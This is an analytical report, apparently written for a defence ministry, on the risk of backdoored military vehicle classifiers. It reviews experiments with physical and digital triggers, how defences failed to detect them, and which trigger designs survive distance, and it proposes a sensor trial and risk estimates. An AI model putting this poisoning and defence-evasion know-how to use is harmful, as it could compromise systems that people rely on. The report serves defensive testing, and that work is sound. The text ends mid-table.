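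Most published experiments don't test whether a trigger would work on a real sensor, because they add it digitally, by changing pixels in finished images. A few simulate a physical trigger, using software to place it where a real object could be, such as on a roof. Very few put a real object in the scene and photograph it, which is the only way to find out how the air, the lens and the camera's processing change its appearance.

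### From a marking on a vehicle to pixels

The width of ground that one pixel covers is

$$g = \frac{pR}{f}$$

where $p$ is the width of a pixel on the camera's sensor, $R$ is the distance to the vehicle and $f$ is the focal length of the lens. A marking of width $w$ that faces the camera spans $w/g$ pixels, so doubling the distance halves its width in the image.

Suppose the drone's camera has 4-micrometre pixels and a 100-millimetre lens. At 2 kilometres, each pixel covers 8 centimetres, and a one-metre panel spans about 12 pixels. If the panel lies flat on a roof and the camera looks down at an angle $\theta$ below the horizontal, the panel's height in the image shrinks by a factor of $\sin\theta$. At 30 degrees, the panel is about six pixels high. Many classifiers also shrink each frame before analysing it. Reducing the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels across leaves the panel about four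 pixels wide and two high.

A patch of that size can still show a colour, but not a fine pattern. Haze and rain lower its contrast, movement blurs it, and video compression discards small details. An attacker can prepare for these effects by training the model on many altered versions of the trigger, but training cannot recover a marking that the camera did not resolve. These limits favour large, plain triggers, which need not look suspicious because military vehicles often carry panels, nets and tarpaulins.

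A drone also films the same vehicle in many frames. If the system uses the most common label from a whole pass, a trigger that works on 40% of frames will usually fail, while one that works on 80% becomes more dependable. The attack success rates below are all for single images.

### Ordinary cameras

The most thorough public test of physical objects as triggers was on face recognition. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven wearable triggers, taking 3,205 pictures indoors and outdoors. They then fine-tuned three public face-recognition networks to identify the volunteers. A quarter of the training pictures showed a trigger and were labelled with a false name.

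| Trigger | VGG16: clean accuracy | VGG16: attack success | ResNet50: clean accuracy | ResNet50: attack success | DenseNet: clean accuracy | DenseNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 100% | – | 99% | – | 100% | – |
| Coloured stickers | 98% | 100% | 90% | 98% | 90% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Temporary tattoos (two designs) | 99% | 99% | 90% | 99% | 92–93% | 95% |
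| White tape | 98% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 81% |
| Bandana | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Earrings | 92% | 69% | 89% | 58% | 63% | 85% |

A quarter is a large share, but the training set had only about 430 clean pictures, so about 140 poisoned ones were enough. In another test, the researchers mixed the volunteers' pictures with those of 65 public figures and poisoned only some of the volunteers' pictures. Sunglasses, tattoos and the bandana still triggered the backdoor at least 97% of the time. The success rate fell to 85% for the stickers and 68% for the tape.

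Earrings worked badly as triggers because they sit at the edge of the face, and the networks relied mostly on the middle. Sunglasses and bandanas also became less effective when they were off the face, with success rates falling from 98–99% to 72–81%. A vehicle classifier might likewise respond more strongly to a marking on a turret than to one on a mudguard, though the study didn't test vehicles.

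When Wenger and colleagues blurred or compressed the test images, or added noise to them, the larger triggers often kept working after accuracy on images without a trigger had visibly dropped. The ministry therefore cannot count on bad weather to disable a large trigger before it reduces the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

The attacker did not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger either. The researchers used software to paste sunglasses and bandanas into training pictures, and real ones then activated the backdoor about as reliably as pasted ones. Someone poisoning a vehicle dataset might paste panels onto public pictures of tanks.

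They also tried four defences on the six triggers that worked:

- Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for a small change that forces one label, found a backdoor in 60% of the models with stickers, 30% with tape and 10% with sunglasses. It found none in the models with tattoos or the bandana.
- Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in the training data, found 41–45% of the poisoned pictures. Removing them and retraining cut the attack success rate by less than 2%.
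- Activation Clustering, which groups training pictures by the neurons they activate, found 41–54% of the poisoned pictures, but its false-positive rate was 58–74%.
- STRIP, which blends each incoming picture with others to see whether the label stays fixed, caught 11–41% of pictures with the trigger.

These defences rely on a trigger producing unusual activity inside the network. Wenger and colleagues found that pictures containing real objects used as triggers activated many of the same neurons as clean pictures, probably because similar objects appear in ordinary photographs.

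Most of the pictures were well-lit, straight-on headshots, taken in far easier conditions than a drone would have. The researchers also ran a small test on nine categories of object, with a yellow emoji sticker as the trigger. Clean accuracy and attack success both exceeded 90% once a tenth of the training pictures contained the sticker.

#### Object detectors

Object detectors give an attacker more options, because the trigger can make objects vanish or false ones appear. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) photographed a real mug from several sides, cut it out of the photographs and pasted it into pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They varied its size and position during training so that the detector would respond to it anywhere. For comparison, they trained another detector with the BadNets method, always putting a trigger in the top left corner.

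The table gives results for a trigger 50 pixels wide in a picture 640 pixels wide. The clean score is mean average precision, which measures how accurately the detector labels and locates objects. A detector trained without a backdoor scored 72.2.

| Attacker's aim | Method | Clean score | Success in the corner | Average success across the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label objects as people | BadNets | 70.5 | 85.2% | 4.5% |
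| Label objects as people | DETOUR | 70.2 | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Hide one category | BadNets | 71.1 | 99.6% | 9.7% |
| Hide one category | DETOUR | 71.7 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Create false objects | BadNets | 72.4 | 100% | 27.4% |
| Create false objects | DETOUR | 72.2 | 100% | 99.6% |

The mug affected objects elsewhere in the picture, so a trigger for a vehicle detector might not have to be on the vehicle. A single object left beside a convoy might be enough.

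The results are less convincing about distance. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues trained a detector with a 50-pixel trigger and then resized the trigger. The attack success rate was 87% at 50 pixels, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. Training with several sizes should help, but the main results cover only triggers 50 and 70 pixels wide, and the panel in the drone example is four pixels wide. For attacks meant to cause wrong labels, the success rate formula also counts a picture as a success if just one object in it gets the attacker's label.

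The attacker poisoned 30% of the training pictures to cause wrong labels and 70% to make objects disappear. COCO has about 118,000 training pictures, so even 30% is more than 35,000. A dishonest contractor under Offer A or a publisher under Offer C could poison that many, but a single labeller could not. The mug was real, but the researchers added it digitally to both the training and the test pictures, so no camera recorded it in the light and shadows of those scenes.

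### Satellite and aerial photographs

Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) were the first to test backdoors on satellite images, and the work is also a chapter of Brewer's dissertation, *Deep Learning from Space* (2022). They digitally added a white square, 25 pixels on each side, to the corner of images from UC Merced, a collection showing 21 kinds of land use, and from a second collection showing roads of varying quality. In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that their attack had a high success rate and that Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering did not always detect the backdoor.

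In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi repeated the white-square attack on UC Merced and on AID, a larger collection of Google Earth scenes. They poisoned 30% of the training images and counted any wrong label as a success.

| Network | Images | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
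| AlexNet | UC Merced | 90.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| AlexNet | AID | 89.4% | 87.5% | 99.1% |
| ResNet18 | UC Merced | 95.7% | 83.7% | 45.1% |
| ResNet18 | AID | 94.7% | 93.1% | 93.6% |

On UC Merced, ResNet18 lost 12 points of clean accuracy, which an acceptance test should reveal. The attack was much harder to notice on AID, which had nearly five times as many training images.

The square would be difficult to build. Each pixel in UC Merced covers 30 centimetres, so each 25-pixel side would be 7.5 metres long, about the length of a tank's hull and twice its width. In AID, where a pixel covers between half a metre and 8 metres, each side would be at least 12.5 metres long.

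Dräger and colleagues also designed a less visible trigger by blending the broad light and dark areas of another picture into the whole image. With ResNet18, its best version succeeded 88.8% of the time on UC Merced and 97.6% on AID. Someone with access to the image files could add such a trigger, but an object on the ground could not reproduce it.

The white square was much less effective when the network had to label every pixel. Across four networks and two image collections, the networks mislabeled 9–42% of pixels, and the lower figures may be little more than their ordinary error rates. The blended trigger caused errors in 83–90% of pixels. A vehicle detector labels small parts of an image, so high success rates on whole scenes may overstate how much a small trigger would affect the detector.

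#### Images with many colour bands

Satellites often record infrared and other bands as well as visible light. Islam and colleagues studied EuroSAT, which contains 27,000 images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, each with 13 bands. They digitally added a bright square to 10% of the training images in each of ten land categories and labelled those images "river". They tried eight defences, including Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering and STRIP, and all had difficulty detecting or removing the backdoor.

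They then put the square in only some of the bands. To choose these bands, they trained a clean network and measured which bands it relied on to recognise rivers. None of the eight defences stopped this version, and several of them assume that a trigger appears in every band.

An enemy on the ground would struggle to reproduce the trigger. Even in the sharpest bands, a EuroSAT pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres. The enemy would also need a material that looked bright in the six chosen bands and ordinary in the rest. One of the six is meant for detecting high cloud, at a wavelength that water vapour absorbs so strongly that almost no light from the ground reaches the satellite. The experiment is therefore evidence of a risk from people who can edit satellite data, but it provides little evidence about camouflage.

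#### A simulated rooftop trigger that mostly failed

*Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a physical trigger. Its classifier labeled satellite images of Shanghai by whether they contained a building, and the attacker wanted to hide buildings by putting a patterned patch on the roof. Software found the buildings in the test images and kept each patch inside the outline of a roof. In the training images, the patches appeared only where there were no buildings.

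The classifier was 93% accurate before the attack. When the most effective patch appeared on roofs, accuracy fell by 11%, to about 83%. With every other version, the classifier kept at least 96% of its original accuracy, and in one case its accuracy rose slightly. Poisoning 30% of the training data worked no better than poisoning 1%.

Lanier and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. The classifier may not have been accurate enough for the attack to work, the patch varied from image to image, and the network could learn to recognise buildings while ignoring the patch. The attack was also clean-label, meaning that the poisoned training images were correctly labelled as containing no buildings, and such attacks are generally weaker. The negative result is useful evidence that backdoors do not transfer easily to overhead images, but a plain, unchanging panel with false labels might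 have worked better. In the same study, adversarial examples worked against a similar classifier without poisoning.

### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite, and armed forces use it to recognise vehicles and ships at night and through cloud. It sends out radio waves and records the echoes, which depend on an object's shape, material and orientation, so the colour of a marking does not affect the image. A flat metal plate reflects most of the energy away unless it faces the radar, while three plates joined as a corner send it back over a wide range of angles. A vehicle's image also changes greatly as the vehicle turns.

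Echoes from the vehicle and the trigger can strengthen or cancel each other. Suppose that both fall within one pixel, and write $s$ and $t$ for their waves. The pixel's brightness is

$$I = |s+t|^2 = |s|^2 + |t|^2 + 2|s||t|\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the difference in phase, meaning how far the peaks of one wave lag behind those of the other. If $|s| = 1$ and $|t| = 2$, the brightness can be anything from 1 to 9, and without the trigger it would be 1. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving the trigger 7.5 millimetres closer to the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, enough to turn the brightest result into the dimmest. The same trigger can therefore appear bright on one pass and be almost invisible on the next.

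Similar interference among the many small reflectors in the scene produces speckle, a grainy pattern over the whole image. The standard deviation of the brightness is $1/\sqrt{L}$ times the average brightness, where $L$ is the number of independent looks that the radar averages, so with one look the two are equal. Speckle can hide a faint trigger from a defender, but it can also keep the trigger from working.

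*CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on classifiers trained on MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of radar images of military vehicles, and on FUSAR-Ship, a collection of satellite radar images of ships. The trigger is random noise in scattered pixels. A search program looks for versions of the trigger that succeed often and change the image little, while keeping the classifier's accuracy on clean images close to that of a classifier without the backdoor. The paper reports that the attack outperformed five earlier ones on six kinds of network, in both success rate and invisibility. Zeng and colleagues added the trigger digitally, and scattered noise pixels do not correspond to any obvious object an enemy could fix to a tank.

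#### Classifiers that several organisations train together

Allies may want to train a radar classifier together without sharing their images. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a group of ten participants, some of them malicious. The malicious participants digitally added a trigger, a bright patch three pixels wide, and hid it among the image's broad light and dark areas.

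The table shows attack success rates when the attackers poisoned every round of training. The ranges reflect how unevenly the participants' data covered the categories.

| How the server combines the changes | MSTAR | OpenSARShip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging, no defence | 96–99% | 97–100% |
| Median of the changes | 57–71% | 59–74% |
| Lockdown, an earlier defence | 21–30% | 24–33% |
| Hou and colleagues' defence | 7–10% | 9–13% |

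With no attackers, ordinary averaging gave a clean accuracy of 95.0% on MSTAR and 92.8% on the ship images. When three of the ten participants attacked in every round, clean accuracy fell to 89.4% and 88.5%. The new defence kept it at 92.2% and 90.5%.

The defence compares the participants' changes to find unusual patterns, trains the classifier on images with realistic speckle and a simulated trigger, and gives less weight to participants who behave erratically. The published formula for those training images includes the trigger pattern, which a real defender would have to estimate, so the success rates may be too high. The method also needs several participants to compare, so the ministry could not use it under any of its three offers, each of which has one party doing the training.

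Hou and colleagues modelled speckle but not how a real reflector's echo changes with angle and position. They cite a 2025 paper on "physically realizable" radar triggers, in which F. Zeng, Y. Chen and others used a mathematical model of how simple shapes reflect radar. Showing that a trigger could exist as an object is a step towards a practical attack, but a radar image of a trigger that had been built would be stronger evidence.

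### What no public study has shown

The table compares the experiments with the attack the ministry fears. It includes the sticky note that Gu and colleagues put on a stop sign.

| Experiment | Trigger was a real object | Sensor recorded it in the scene | View from above | Military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, sticky note | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wenger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
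| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No, pasted in | No | No |
| Brewer; Dräger and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Islam and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lanier and colleagues | No, simulated | No | Yes | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes, and ships |
| Hou and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes, and ships |

No public study appears to have planted a backdoor in a military vehicle classifier, put the trigger on a real vehicle and recorded it from a drone, a satellite or a radar aircraft. Nor has anyone published measurements of how well such a trigger works at different ranges and viewing angles. Researchers have studied physical triggers more for detectors at ground level. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, *Detector Collapse* (2024), that causes missed and false detections in the physical world.

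The ministry should not treat this gap as evidence of safety. Armed forces could run such trials in secret, and a large, plain marking could physically work as a trigger at short range. The gap does mean that nobody can assume a 99% success rate from one of these papers would hold for a drone 2 kilometres away.

### A test plan for the vehicle classifier

The ministry can run a trial with real vehicles and its own drone. The trial needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even for a sealed model under Offer A. The ministry should choose the markings and objects after the supplier delivers the model, and keep them secret.

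Staff first test the camera by putting plain panels of several sizes on a vehicle, filming them at each operating range, and examining the images after compression and resizing. They look for the smallest marking still visible in the images the classifier receives at each distance. Staff can then paste a few hundred markings and objects into existing footage and run the classifier on the results. Wenger and colleagues' results with pasted and real objects suggest that this is a reasonable way to decide what to build, although an object that has no effect when pasted in might still work when real.

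The main trial could use these settings:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | A tank, an infantry fighting vehicle, a military lorry and a civilian lorry |
| Markings | 12, including panels, stripes, numbers and the recognition symbols of friendly forces, in different colours and positions |
| Objects | 12, including tarpaulins, nets, crates, fuel drums and branches, some on the vehicles and some beside them |
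| Range | The shortest, usual and longest operating distances |
| Viewing angle | 20, 45 and 70 degrees below the horizontal |
| Direction | Front, rear and both sides |

Staff park the four vehicles together and film them once with nothing added and once with each of the 24 items. For each of these 25 layouts, the drone circles the vehicles nine times, once for every combination of range and angle. Using four viewing directions from each circle gives 3,600 vehicle images. At three minutes a circle, the trial takes just over 11 hours of flying. Staff should film the bare vehicles again on other days to measure ordinary variation, and repeat part of the trial in haze, rain and low sun. If the fielded system also uses an infrared camera, they should film with one too.

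The staff should check every output in the frame. Liu and colleagues' results suggest looking for missed vehicles, detections of vehicles that aren't there, and wrong labels on vehicles some distance from the item.

Some items will confuse any classifier, since a tarpaulin can hide the features that distinguish a tank. The ministry therefore needs a reference classifier that it trained itself, from random weights and on data that it has checked. Write $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the supplied classifier's accuracy without and with an item, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the reference classifier's. The unexplained drop is

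$$E = (a_0 - a_1) - (r_0 - r_1)$$

Suppose a tarpaulin cuts the supplied classifier's accuracy from 94% to 70% and the reference's from 90% to 68%. The drops are 24 and 22 points, so $E$ is 2 points, and the tarpaulin is probably just hiding the vehicle. If an orange panel cuts the supplied classifier's accuracy to 12% but the reference's only to 88%, $E$ is 80 points. Staff should then film the panel in other positions, sizes and colours, and on one vehicle at a time.

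A large drop could come from sabotage or from a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that the model acquired from its training data without anyone planting it. For example, orange panels might have appeared only on civilian lorries in the training images. In either case, the ministry should not field the classifier until it has dealt with the weakness, because an enemy who discovered it could use it.

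### What a clean result would establish

If an item causes no errors in $n$ independent images, the ministry can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The plan gives 144 images of each item, so the limit is about 2%, averaged over all the ranges and angles in the trial. Each combination of range and angle has only 16 images, which raises the limit for that combination to 17%. Images from the same flight also resemble one another, so the real limits are higher. A clean result is therefore good evidence that none of the 24 items reliably fools the classifier under the conditions tested, but weaker evidence against a trigger that works only occasionally or at one angle.

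Testing a list of 24 triggers gives poor evidence about all other triggers. If an attacker picked at random from 2,000 plausible combinations of object, colour and position, the list would have a 1.2% chance of including the right one. The chance may be somewhat higher, because a backdoor can respond to objects that resemble its trigger. But an attacker could also require two objects together, and 24 items alone make 276 pairs.

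If measurements of the camera show that a marking smaller than 40 centimetres leaves no visible trace at the usual range, the ministry can treat all markings that small as unlikely triggers at that range, whatever their design. It would have to repeat the measurements after fitting a better camera or flying closer.

Neither part of the trial covers an attacker who can alter the images between the camera and the classifier. Such an attacker can use faint patterns across the whole image, like those of Dräger and colleagues, which panels and tarpaulins would not reproduce.

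## Estimating how likely sabotage is and how much harm it would do

A trigger that works perfectly on a drone's camera harms nobody unless several other things also go the adversary's way. To profit from a backdoor, an adversary has to:

1. gain access to the data, the training or the weights;
2. plant a backdoor that the ministry's acceptance tests miss;
3. have the backdoor survive any training the ministry does afterwards;
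4. get the trigger in front of the sensor in a form the classifier recognises;
5. cause an error that changes somebody's decision.

Let $p_1$ be the chance of gaining access, and $p_2$ to $p_5$ the chance of each later step if everything before it has succeeded. The chance of harm is

$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, p_5$$

If each step had a 50% chance of success, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. A single step with a chance near zero makes the whole chain unlikely to succeed, however easy the other steps are.

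| Step | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Real break-ins, look-alike packages and dishonest insiders | How often adversaries try to reach military classifiers |
| Planting a backdoor | Many successful experiments | Any confirmed case outside a laboratory |
| Surviving later training | Experiments with success rates from 0% to 100% | Tests on a military vehicle detector |
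| Delivering the trigger | Mostly digital experiments, with a few real objects | A trial with a military vehicle seen from above |
| Changing a decision | Accidents that followed honest errors | Any measurement for a backdoor |

Access is the best-documented step. Reese and colleagues list several legal cases against insiders, including allegations that former Tesla engineers took Autopilot code to a Chinese company and that a Google employee stole AI secrets to start a business in China. These cases suggest that even rich technology companies struggle to stop staff from misusing access. However, they concern theft, and permission to read a file does not always include permission to change it.

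### The record of real incidents

Official sources appear to disagree about whether anyone has gone further and carried out sabotage. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden trigger in real use, but the guidance that NCSC New Zealand and its partners published two months later treats the poisoning of training data as a fact.

The American finding is based on public reports and a search by the TrojAI teams, who ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The search did not cover military models, and the detectors can miss backdoors. Reese and colleagues warn that the result does not guarantee safety.

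The value of such a negative result depends on how likely anyone is to notice a backdoor and publish it. Suppose that 100 backdoored models were in use around the world, and that each had a 1% chance of coming to public attention. The chance of no public case at all would be

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

With 1,000 backdoored models, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 0.004%. If the 1% figure is roughly right, the lack of cases is good evidence against thousands of backdoored models but poor evidence against a few dozen.

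The multinational guidance gives two pieces of evidence for its claim, both in a short case study. One is "joint reporting on AI data security", which NCSC New Zealand and its partners say confirmed the poisoning. The link leads to *AI Data Security* (2025), which NSA wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners. It explains how an attacker could poison public collections and calls the methods "viable threats", but it names no victim, attacker or date. Its cost figures come from Carlini and colleagues, who found no sign of a real attack. The agencies may know of secret cases, but neither document mentions any, so "confirmed" overstates what they published.

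The other support is unnamed research from 2025 which found that "several organisations" had suffered data poisoning. This may be a survey by the compliance company IO, in which 26% of 3,001 British and American security managers said that their organisations had suffered it in the past year. The guidance has replaced a survey figure with the same phrase elsewhere. In the first version of NCSC New Zealand's guidance, from October 2025, a case study on data leaks cited a survey in which 13% of organisations reported breaches of their AI systems. The March 2026 version has "several organisations" instead of the 13% figure.

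If IO's survey is the source, it is weak evidence about backdoors. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* describes data poisoning as interference with training data to alter a model's behaviour, which covers much more than hidden triggers. Managers also can't report attacks they haven't noticed, and backdoors are designed to be hard to detect.

The two official claims can both be true, because data poisoning is the wider term. The NSA and its partners count any deliberate insertion of misleading information as poisoning, whether or not it creates a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe real attackers who gradually taught Gmail's spam filter to accept unwanted messages, which is poisoning in this wider sense but involves no hidden trigger. The ministry can therefore assume that some people tamper with training data, while treating planted triggers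 as publicly unconfirmed.

#### The ByteDance intern

The sabotage allegation at ByteDance is closer to what the ministry fears under Offer B. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern tampered with a research project in June and July that year out of anger at how the company allocated resources. It sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and said that its official projects had not been harmed.

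The intern denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive. Almost every published detail comes from ByteDance, which was by then a party to a lawsuit, so the sabotage remains an allegation.

If the company's account is accurate, an intern with ordinary access interfered with training over two months. The motive was a workplace grievance, so the ministry should not limit its list of possible saboteurs to people working for a foreign state. But the intern allegedly disrupted the training, and the company noticed, whereas someone planting a backdoor would try to keep the training looking normal. The case supports a higher estimate of the chance that a saboteur gains access, but provides little evidence about hidden triggers.

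### Cheaper ways to fool a classifier

An adversary can hide a tank from a drone without a supplier's help. The crew can cover it with a net, park it in a barn, or set out inflatable decoys to waste analysts' time. These methods also fool people, whereas a backdoor usually fools only the classifier.

Adversarial examples need no access to the supply chain either. In a RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined how practical such attacks would be against military systems. In a digital test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the target classifier was 73% accurate. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier could cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who had neither its design nor its training data, and had to experiment on a substitute, could still cut it to 18%.

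The physical test was much less successful. The researchers attached printed, brightly patterned patches to a Jeep, placed others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had complete knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. Adding the patches digitally cut detection rates almost to zero. The printed patches disrupted detection at low heights but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer distinguish the patterns. The researchers thought a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at realistic military distances.

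They also argue that video makes hiding harder. Even if a patch fooled the detector on 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still give a correct detection on average every

$$\frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the gaps between correct detections could be much longer than calculated.

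Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put printed patches measuring about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of cars in a car park and filmed them from about 60 metres up. In the examples they show, the detector's score for the presence of a car fell from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, below the 0.5 they required for a detection. Patterned strips on the ground around another car, filmed from the tenth floor of a building, reduced its score from 0.91 to 0.29. The 100-foot limit therefore depends on the camera and the patch. But these researchers also had full knowledge of the detector, and 60 metres is still far short of the ministry's 2 kilometres.

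For other sensors, Zhang and colleagues found that crude methods did as well as sophisticated ones or better:

- In simulated radar images, small corner reflectors placed on vehicles reduced a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored it to 56.
- On voice recordings, added static reduced the accuracy of a system that identifies speakers from 82% to 56%, and a slightly lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. A carefully computed adversarial attack, originally designed to fool transcription software, reduced it only to 70%.

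An adversary who can break into a contractor's network could, for example, steal plans or shut systems down instead of planting a backdoor. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model for an attacker who already has such access.

These arguments should lower the ministry's estimate of how likely anyone is to try to plant a backdoor. They are not conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects with adversarial examples and did not test backdoors or decoys.

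### What a backdoor offers an attacker

| | Camouflage and decoys | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the supply chain | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| What goes in front of the camera | Nets, buildings, copies of vehicles | Usually a detailed, computed pattern | Possibly one plain panel |
| Effect on human viewers | Often fools them too | Usually none | Usually none |
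| The defender's response once it is known | Other sensors, closer inspection | Retraining with the pattern | Retraining or replacing every affected model |

A backdoor appeals to attackers mainly because it is reliable, since they can train the classifier to respond to a plain panel at many sizes and angles. RAND's patches failed above 100 feet because they depended on detailed patterns, so that result does not directly apply to backdoors, although the camera must still resolve the panel.

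Suppose ten tanks drive past a drone, which takes one image of each, and the classifier's errors are independent. A classifier without a backdoor that misses one tank in 20 would have about a one in ten trillion chance of missing all ten. With a backdoor trigger that works on 97% of images, the chance rises to $0.97^{10}$, or 74%. If the trigger works on only 80% of images, the chance is 11%, and at 40% it is about 0.01%. An attacker who wants to hide a whole column therefore needs a trigger that works almost as well in the field as published triggers do in digital tests.

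A backdoor can also lie dormant until the adversary activates it, so a classifier may work well through years of exercises and then fail at the start of a war. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defender who discovers an adversarial attack can often train the model to resist it, so the attacker may be able to use it only once. A backdoor could lose its value just as quickly once discovered, which gives the adversary a reason to save it for an important operation.

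Waiting is risky for the attacker, though, if the backdoor has not been tested. Under Offer C, the person who altered the public model never sees the ministry's finished classifier and cannot be sure that the backdoor survived. Few commanders would rely on an untested trigger to get a column past enemy drones. They might first try it on a single lorry, but they would need a way to learn whether the drone had recognised the lorry, and each trial would give the ministry a chance to notice. Under Offer A, a dishonest employee of the contractor can test the finished model before delivery and would be much more confident that the backdoor worked.

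The ministry should also count only the harm that a backdoor adds. If nets and trees already hide a tank from the drone 50% of the time, a trigger that hides it 80% of the time raises the enemy's chance of hiding it by 30 percentage points.

### A starting estimate for Offer C

Nobody has the data to calculate the chance of sabotage, but the ministry can write down its guesses and see which ones matter. The following figures are invented. Suppose there is:

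- a 2% chance that somebody has planted a backdoor in the public model the ministry chooses, which combines gaining access with planting;
- a 50% chance that the backdoor survives the ministry's fine-tuning;
- a 40% chance that, at some point during the classifier's service, an enemy who knows the trigger gets it in front of a drone in a recognisable form.

The chance that the finished classifier has a working backdoor is

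$$0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01 = 1\%$$

and the chance that it has one and an enemy also delivers the trigger is

$$0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.004 = 0.4\%$$

The table changes the guesses, first one at a time and then together.

| Assumption | Planted | Survives | Trigger delivered | Classifier has a backdoor | Backdoor and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 50% | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Sabotage is rarer | 0.2% | 50% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
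| Sabotage is more common | 10% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Simple backdoor, full retraining | 2% | 10% | 40% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Attacker prepared for fine-tuning | 2% | 90% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.72% |
| Small trigger, distant camera | 2% | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Large trigger, close camera | 2% | 50% | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| All low | 0.2% | 10% | 5% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| All high | 10% | 90% | 80% | 9% | 7.2% |

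The highest result is 7,200 times the lowest, so the ministry should not quote 0.4% as if it were a measurement. The figure for planting is the hardest to improve, because there are no confirmed cases to count. The ministry can learn more about delivery by running a sensor trial, and about survival by planting harmless test backdoors in a copy of the public model, fine-tuning the copy in the usual way and checking whether the backdoors still work. This would show how well its training removes those kinds of backdoor, though a skilled attacker might use a different kind.

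Published attack success rates measure how often a trigger works, not how likely a backdoor is to survive fine-tuning. If a trigger still works on half of all images after fine-tuning, the backdoor has certainly survived, though in a weaker form. A 50% chance of survival means that the ministry thinks a usable backdoor is as likely to remain as not.

#### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying separate averages can understate the risk, because an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the next. Suppose that careful attackers planted half of the backdoors and careless ones the other half:

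| Attacker | Survives | Trigger delivered, if it survives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Careless | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Simple average | 50% | 40% | 32% |

The averages for survival and delivery match the starting figures, and multiplying them gives 20%. But the true chance of both is 32%, because most of the backdoors that survive belong to careful attackers, who also choose better triggers. With a 2% chance of planting, the chance of all three is 0.64% instead of 0.4%. To avoid this error, the ministry should estimate the chance of delivery for a backdoor that has already survived fine-tuning, which in this example is 64% rather than 40%.

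#### Offers A and B

Under Offers A and B, the ministry does no further training that could remove a backdoor from the delivered weights. With the same 2% chance of planting and 40% chance of delivery, the results would therefore double to 2% and 0.8%.

The chance that someone plants a backdoor probably differs between the offers, however, so the ministry needs a separate guess for each. Fewer people have access to a contractor's model or a rented machine than can publish a model on a public site. But those with access may know that the customer is a defence ministry, whereas someone who tampers with a public encoder has to hope that a worthwhile target downloads it.

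### One component in many systems

An attacker who alters a popular component may reach many users at once. The NSA and its partners warn that bad data can compromise the models trained on it and any later models built on those. A military that standardises on one encoder to save money therefore risks having a single backdoor affect many of its classifiers.

Suppose the ministry builds ten classifiers, for drones, satellites and harbour cameras. It can start each from a different publisher's encoder or use the same encoder for all ten. We again assume a 2% chance that someone has planted a backdoor in any given encoder and a 50% chance that a planted backdoor survives in each classifier built from it, with all these chances independent.

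| | Ten different encoders | One shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
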